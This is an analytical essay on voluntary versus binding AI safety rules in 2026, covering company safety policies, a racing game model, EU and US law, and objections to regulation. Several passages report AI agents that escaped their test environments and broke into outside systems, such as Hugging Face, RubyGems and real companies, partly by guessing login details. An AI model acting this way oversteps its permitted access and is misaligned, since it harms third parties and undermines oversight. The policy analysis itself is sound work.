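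Anthropic has also added two kinds of public document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that the company calls ambitious but doesn't treat as hard commitments. Its Risk Reports, published every three to six months, assess the overall danger from its models and explain why it decided to continue. They cover models that only its staff can use if those models pose significant extra risks.

Anthropic still writes the goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public reports. It promised outside review only in certain circumstances, and said when it announced the policy that its current models didn't require such a review. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose its board, the power to request a review and approve the reviewers. It also reported that it had met two of the roadmap's goals. One was to launch ambitious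 research projects on security. Anthropic could meet that goal by starting the projects, whether or not they succeeded, and has since replaced it with more detailed ones.

Anthropic has revised the policy several times since February. The latest version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July. Frequent revision is reasonable when the technology changes this fast, but anyone relying on the policy has to keep checking what it requires.

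Anthropic still delayed training its next model after dropping the promise, according to Lotz's report on Amodei's November essay. A company may therefore delay a model without having promised to, but the public can't rely on it to do so.

### Retreats by other companies

According to the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened their commitments to pause. OpenAI can now adjust some of its safety requirements in response to competitors, and its leaders can overrule its internal safety advisers. Google DeepMind has in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and the reviewers found a similar retreat at Meta. The evidence on these three companies is less detailed than the evidence on Anthropic, and it comes from an organisation that wants stricter rules.

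The reviewers found that none of the developers considers itself bound to apply its safeguards strictly if competitors don't. Each can then cite the others as its reason for doing less. Company leaders have put similar conditions on their recent calls for a slowdown.

The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also reversed their bans on military uses of their AI between 2024 and 2026. However, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model without restrictions, because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract as a result.

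### What voluntary measures have achieved

Before September 2023, no company had published a framework for catastrophic risks from frontier AI. Williams and Freund count 12 companies that now have one, including Anthropic. Anthropic claims some of the credit because OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its own. The timing is consistent with this claim, but governments were also pressing companies to act in the same period.

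Anthropic also developed software to meet its framework's requirements on chemical and biological weapons. The software checks users' requests and the model's answers, and blocks dangerous material. Anthropic introduced it for some models in May 2025 and has kept it since. Some other companies have adopted similar filters for material on biological weapons.

Outside testing has become more common too. Of the 16 White House signatories, only OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements by the end of 2024 to give a US government institute access to their models. Anthropic has a page listing its voluntary commitments, where it names the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and the nonprofit METR among the organisations that have tested its models. Readers can compare the company's promises with what it says it has done. Wang and colleagues recommend that other companies publish similar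 pages.

This testing still has large gaps. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that almost no company gets a truly independent review of its own safety tests, and that some pay the outsiders who examine their models. No company they reviewed had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model helps people cause harm. OpenAI disclosed that some outside testing finished only after its staff had been using the model widely for some time. Testing that finishes then can still protect the public from a dangerous release, but it is too late to prevent an accident during the earlier use inside the company.

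California, New York and the EU now require developers of frontier AI to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Williams and Freund trace these rules partly to the companies' own voluntary policies. Since December 2025 Anthropic has kept a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its legal duties, but it can still change its voluntary policy at will.

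## The case for binding rules, premise by premise

A government that accepts the first three premises of the case for binding rules could still respond by funding research or asking companies to try harder. The argument for new laws depends on the last two premises, which are that voluntary commitments are not enough and that binding rules would do better with acceptable downsides.

### Why sincere companies might not keep their promises

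Several leading companies have weakened their pledges to pause, and outsiders can't confirm many of their other promises. The companies may have acted in bad faith, but even sincere companies would have reasons to fall short of their commitments.

One reason is that other people bear much of the cost of carelessness. Suppose extra testing would cost a company €1 million and prevent fraud that would cost the public €5 million. If the fraud would cost the company only €200,000 in refunds and bad publicity, it loses €800,000 by testing, although society as a whole gains €4 million. A conscientious manager might pay for the tests anyway, but she would have to defend the decision to shareholders every time.

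Customers also can't see how careful a company is. They can tell which chatbot writes better code, but not which developer protects its models better against theft. A careless company can make the same claims as a careful one, so the careful one finds it hard to charge more for its precautions.

Competition is a harder problem, because a company that is willing to pay for safety can still lose to its rivals. The table illustrates the prisoner's dilemma that makes companies reluctant to slow down alone. Two companies each choose whether to race ahead or hold back until a new model is safe, and the numbers show how well each company does overall.

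| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore A's best choice whatever B does, and the same is true for B. A promise to hold back doesn't change these payoffs, so both race and get 1, although each would get 3 if both held back.

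Now suppose a law takes 2 points from any company that races. Racing against a cautious rival then brings 2 points (4 − 2), which is less than the 3 from holding back. Racing against another racer brings −1 (1 − 2), which is less than the 0 from holding back. Both companies therefore do better by holding back, and neither incurs the penalty. Any penalty above 1 would have this effect, because without the law racing brings one point more than holding back in each case.

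The result changes if B is in a country where the law doesn't apply. B still does best by racing. A would get −1 by racing because of the penalty, so it does better to hold back and get 0. The law therefore gives B the lead and a payoff of 4.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) similarly argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company concedes that this hasn't happened yet. It recommends that third parties judge the safety of all relevant frontier developers, and that countries harmonise their rules if they regulate. Anthropic has an interest in this argument, which excuses its own retreat, but whether the argument is sound doesn't depend on who makes it.

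### Which assumptions carry the result

The result depends most on the assumption that a company gains by racing alone. If an accident would drive away so many customers that a lone racer got only 2, each company would do best by copying its rival. Both could then hold back without penalty, as long as each could see the other doing so. A law requiring disclosure or inspection might be enough in that case. But customers don't seem to punish accidents that severely. OpenAI reported more than a billion weekly users in September 2026, two months after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

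The example also assumes that the companies choose only once. If they chose repeatedly, each could threaten to race for good once the other did. A company that always held back would get 3 every round, while one that broke ranks would get 4 once and 1 from then on. If a company values each round at a fraction d of the one before, holding back is at least as good when

3/(1 − d) ≥ 4 + d/(1 − d), which simplifies to d ≥ 1/3.

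So two companies that care enough about the future could restrain each other without a law, provided that neither could race in secret. The threat of punishment fails if a company expects the first developer of self-improving AI to win permanently, because no one could punish the winner afterward.

A penalty also has to be likely. If a regulator catches only half of those who race, the expected penalty is 1 (2 × 0.5), which no longer outweighs the extra point from racing.

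Finally, the table includes only the two companies. If each racing company did separate damage to the public, stopping one would halve the damage even if the other carried on. This is roughly the case with abusive images. But if the danger came mainly from whichever company was furthest ahead, a law that stopped only the more careful company could make things worse. Loss of control is probably closer to the second case, so international reach matters much more for frontier rules than for rules about deepfakes.

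### The instruments and the harms they suit

Legislators have five main instruments, which they can combine.

| Instrument | What the law does | Where it helps most | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Makes companies publish risks, safety practices and serious incidents | Dangers that officials don't yet understand | A company can disclose a danger and carry on |
| Mandatory testing | Makes companies check a system for specified dangers | Weapons, cyberattacks, products for children | Tests can miss a danger |
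| Licensing | Requires official permission to train or release a system | Disasters that nobody could repair afterwards | Slow, and hardest on new companies |
| Liability | Makes companies pay for harm they cause | Deaths, injuries and losses with identifiable victims | Comes after the harm, and proof can be difficult |
| Prohibition | Bans a use or a product outright | Uses with no legitimate purpose, such as AI "nudification" | Needs a clear definition and somebody to enforce it |

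Liability would fix the €1 million testing decision, because a company that had to repay the full €5 million would choose to test. It works much less well for catastrophes. Suppose a company worth €2 billion runs a 1% risk of causing €50 billion of damage. The expected damage is €500 million, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is at most €20 million. Courts would be no use after an extinction. Legislators who worry about disasters this large therefore tend to prefer rules that apply before release.

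When chatbots are linked to self-harm, lawsuits can compensate families, while testing might prevent some of the deaths. The United Nations' *From AI to ‘killer robots’* reports that Secretary-General António Guterres proposed that no company should offer children an AI system without child-specific safety testing and independent oversight. Guterres compares this with the testing of medicines and toys. In discrimination cases, a refused applicant mainly needs the organisation to keep records and explain its decision.

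A rule for frontier models does very little about deepfakes. California's frontier law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, but an image generator trained with a thousandth of that could still make fake nudes from people's photographs. A ban on nudification tools would not stop a model from escaping its test environment, so a government worried about both problems has to pass at least two kinds of rule.

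### The law at the end of 2026

The European Union and parts of the United States now have binding rules on AI. The EU's AI Act, in force since 2024, bans some uses of AI, regulates others according to risk, and sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide updated in October 2026, explains when each part applies.

| Date | What applies |
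|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on eight practices, including social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models, without fines |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties, and most of the Act's remaining rules |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that make sexual images without consent or child abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications |
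| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products |

The last two dates are late because the EU amended the Act in 2026. Companies that follow official technical standards can presume they comply with the Act, but the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published just one of the standards for high-risk AI. The European Parliament's guide lists the missing standards as one reason for the delay.

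The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can now evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). These powers apply to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based. A Commission spokesman said in September that the Office could even recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

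**The United States.** There is no general federal AI law, but AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier developers' transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a safety framework, and requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Congress has also addressed one present harm through the Take It Down Act of 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

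President Trump and some members of Congress want to override state AI laws. The Senate rejected a ban on such laws by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal them.

Two drafts from 2026 would override state laws and impose federal duties. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes one, a bipartisan proposal that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group said the proposal did too little about advanced AI.

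*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a stronger draft by Senate negotiators, which would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, again in exchange for overriding state laws. Neither draft appears to have become law.

An override could improve safety. Replacing three states' disclosure rules with a federal power to block dangerous models would make American law much stricter. But if the federal duties were weaker than the state rules, states would be unable to respond for three years, a long time at the current pace of AI development.

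**The United Kingdom.** Britain has no general AI law. Regulators apply existing legislation in their own fields. Ofcom, for example, investigated X over Grok under the Online Safety Act. In their December letter to the prime minister, Open Rights Group and the other signatories claim that demands for transparency and accountability come from campaigners, industry and people across the political spectrum. The government has not yet introduced the bill they want.

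### Early evidence of compliance

The clearest early evidence comes from incidents in which AI agents left their test environments. Besides OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that a Google model entered three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test, partly by guessing login details it believed the test allowed it to use.

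Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules. Mätzler describes the office's earlier approach as "very cooperative". The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

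Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the incidents. According to Constantin's summary of the report, both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the regulator judged these insufficient and sent legal requests. This is a small but direct comparison between voluntary and compulsory disclosure, since the companies first chose what to hand over and the regulator could then insist on more. It isn't yet evidence that the law has made any model safer.

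Soares reports that OpenAI also didn't submit a legally required report after its models escaped testing in May 2026 and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. The duty to report serious incidents had applied since August 2025, but the Commission couldn't impose fines until August 2026. This suggests that a legal duty without a penalty may work little better than a promise, though it is only one case and OpenAI may have disputed that the duty applied.

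The EU's labelling rules have had a quicker response. More than 180 organisations, including OpenAI, have signed a code of practice on marking AI-made content, according to the Chinese business news service Yicai (2026). The number of signatories doesn't measure the benefit, which depends on whether people see the labels and believe them. The ban on nudification tools is only days old.

Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 didn't apply to the attack on Hugging Face. As passed, the law counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. It has a separate category for models that deceive their developers in ways that increase catastrophic risk. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The gap in SB 53 is evidence that a binding rule can miss the kind of event it seems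 designed for.

### Slower innovation

Opponents argue that rules delay or prevent useful products, and that nobody notices the loss. For example, patients can't complain about a diagnostic tool that a start-up never built. Rules may also do the most harm when their requirements are unclear. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the 2026 amendment only gave the EU more time.

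*EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports the Commission's estimate that compliance adds €23,850 to €40,400 in costs for certain high-risk systems. For a company with one such system, that is between 1.2% and 2% of annual turnover if turnover is €2 million, but at most 0.002% if it is €2 billion. These figures exclude the cost of delay, which could be larger.

AI rules are too new for anyone to have measured their effect on innovation, but the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, is a partial precedent. Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store and estimated that the law caused about a third of available apps to leave. The number of new apps then fell by half. The study is strong evidence that technology regulation can cause large hidden harms, although it did not estimate the value of the privacy people gained.

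The comparison is closest for the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses, which will cover many ordinary businesses. It is much weaker for frontier rules, which apply to a few companies that already spend enormous sums on each model. Publishing a safety framework is a trivial expense for them. Licensing could seriously delay even these companies, so the objection is stronger against licensing than against disclosure.

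### An advantage for China

This objection is most precise in the competition example, where the rival beyond the law's reach is a Chinese company. Critics add that authoritarian governments might use the most powerful systems against their own citizens and other countries.

How far a company would fall behind depends on the rule. A moratorium might set it back years, while a duty to report incidents might take a few employees a few days. Some safety rules could help preserve an American lead. For example, if a law made companies protect their models against theft, foreign spies would find it harder to copy the results of American research.

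Chinese companies are also subject to some binding rules. EU rules cover any developer that offers a model in Europe, so a Chinese company would have to comply or give up those customers. China itself has regulated public generative AI services since 2023 and has required labels on AI-made content since September 2025. China's rules deal more with content than with loss of control, so they offer limited reassurance about frontier risks, but they show that China is willing to restrict its own companies.

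None of this helps with a model that a Chinese company develops in secret and uses only in China. The objection is therefore a strong argument against a long halt by one country, but a weak one against disclosure, testing and security requirements that take little time.

### Capture by large companies

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Dario Amodei's November proposals "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The term means that an industry has bent regulation to serve its own interests. Sacks had made a similar charge against Anthropic in October 2025, accusing it of fear-mongering and harming start-ups.

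There are good reasons to take the charge seriously. Large companies can spread the cost of lawyers and testers over billions in revenue, while a start-up can't. Officials also depend on the leading developers for technical advice, so those developers can steer a law towards requirements they already meet. The GDPR again provides some evidence. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) studied more than 27,000 leading websites and found that the sites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for EU visitors a week after enforcement began. They dropped small suppliers more readily than large ones, which raised market concentration by 17%, largely to the benefit of Google and Facebook. Most of the overall change had faded by the end of 2018.

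Legislators can reduce this danger by exempting small companies, as California did by reserving its strictest duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The law then places the greatest burden on the companies Sacks accuses of wanting it. A start-up that grows past the threshold would face new costs, but by then it could afford them.

Industry influence seems to have weakened California’s AI safety law. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the law lost safety and liability provisions after lobbying by technology companies. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments also narrowed the range of employees the law protects when they report dangers. Such capture is a reason for stricter rules and more independent officials, the opposite of what Sacks wants.

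A company's motives don't determine whether its proposal is good. Anthropic might profit from mandatory testing that also protects the public. It is better to ask whether the rule would still make sense if a company with no stake in it had suggested it, and whether smaller rivals could still compete under it.

### Rules written before anyone understands the danger

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators later had to add a chapter on general-purpose models. Critics can argue that early rules write outdated assumptions into law, and they can cite the escape of AI agents from testing as a strong example.

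Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the AI Act is product legislation, built around the moment a company puts something on the market. The agents that broke into outside systems did so during testing. The Act exempts research and testing before release, and lawyers cited by Constantin say it therefore doesn't cover the incidents. The Commission disagrees and says developers' duties begin with a model's main training run. The exemption doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", but it isn't obvious that a model's accidental escape counts as such a test.

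Supporters of regulation reply that legislators can write rules that produce the missing evidence. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), originally published by the Carnegie Endowment, describes SB 53 as a law of this kind. In its account, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check the claims. Legislators can then use what they learn to write more specific rules.

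That approach works only if companies have to disclose the events that matter. SB 53 defines an incident so narrowly that it left out one of the most informative events of 2026. Legislators could fix this fairly easily by requiring reports whenever a model gains access to outside systems without permission, whether or not anyone is hurt. Such reports would be useful even without a complete theory of AI risk.

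The objection is stronger against detailed technical requirements, which may be obsolete before they take effect. A law could instead set a general duty and let a regulator update the details, though companies would be less sure what they have to do. An expiry date would also help, because legislators would have to review the rule rather than leave a bad one in place.

### Existing law may be enough

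Fraud, defamation and discrimination are illegal whether or not someone uses AI, and the families suing OpenAI are relying largely on existing law. A critic can reasonably cite the Grok case to argue that governments should enforce the laws they have before adding new ones, which may also conflict with existing law.

The European Commission says on its *AI Act* page that existing legislation gives some protection but is "insufficient to address the specific challenges" of AI. It adds that people often can't find out why an AI system made a decision, such as rejecting a job applicant. A law against discrimination already forbids the unfair decision, but the applicant still needs evidence. Requiring the employer to keep records would make that law easier to use.

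Accidents involving agents expose a different gap. Criminal laws against hacking usually require intent, and a company whose agent escapes can say it did not intend the escape. Gori raises a similar problem with the EU's rules on liability for defective products, which let a manufacturer argue that a product left its control against its will. Courts might decide that the company should have taken better precautions, but finding out could take years of litigation.

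Existing law also deals mostly with harm that has already happened. That is often good enough for a false statement about a person, which a company can correct and pay for, but not for an engineered pandemic. The objection is therefore fairly convincing for many present harms, where better enforcement may achieve more than another statute, but unconvincing for catastrophic ones.

### Weak enforcement

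A law can burden honest companies without restraining the others. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). More than 30 companies received the first requests for information, according to Agence Europe, so the unit has roughly one person per company. Yicai reports that only eight of the EU's 27 member states had told the Commission their contact authority by March 2026, although the deadline was August 2025.

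Regulators may also find out about incidents too late. Yicai reported that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, complained that the EU learned about the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, warned in Soares' article that a developer ordered to withdraw a model could say it had switched to a different one.

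Large maximum fines don't solve this problem if companies rarely have to pay them. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million in the EU. If it thought it had a one-in-ten chance of paying that amount, the expected cost would be €60 million, and breaking the rule would still be profitable if an early release was worth €200 million. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is even less of a deterrent for a company of that size.

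The threat of losing access to the European market may matter more than any fine. Refusing a request for information is itself an offence, so a company can't just stay silent. These powers give even a small regulator some leverage over a large company, if the company believes the regulator will use them. Benifei wants the Commission to give the AI Office more money, expertise and political support so that it can act immediately.

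Pandit suggests that regulators specify in advance what they could require after an incident, such as cutting a model off from the internet until its developer has fixed the problem. Compliance with such an order would be easier to check than a general promise to improve safety. The order would also delay the developer, and companies in a race value time more than money.
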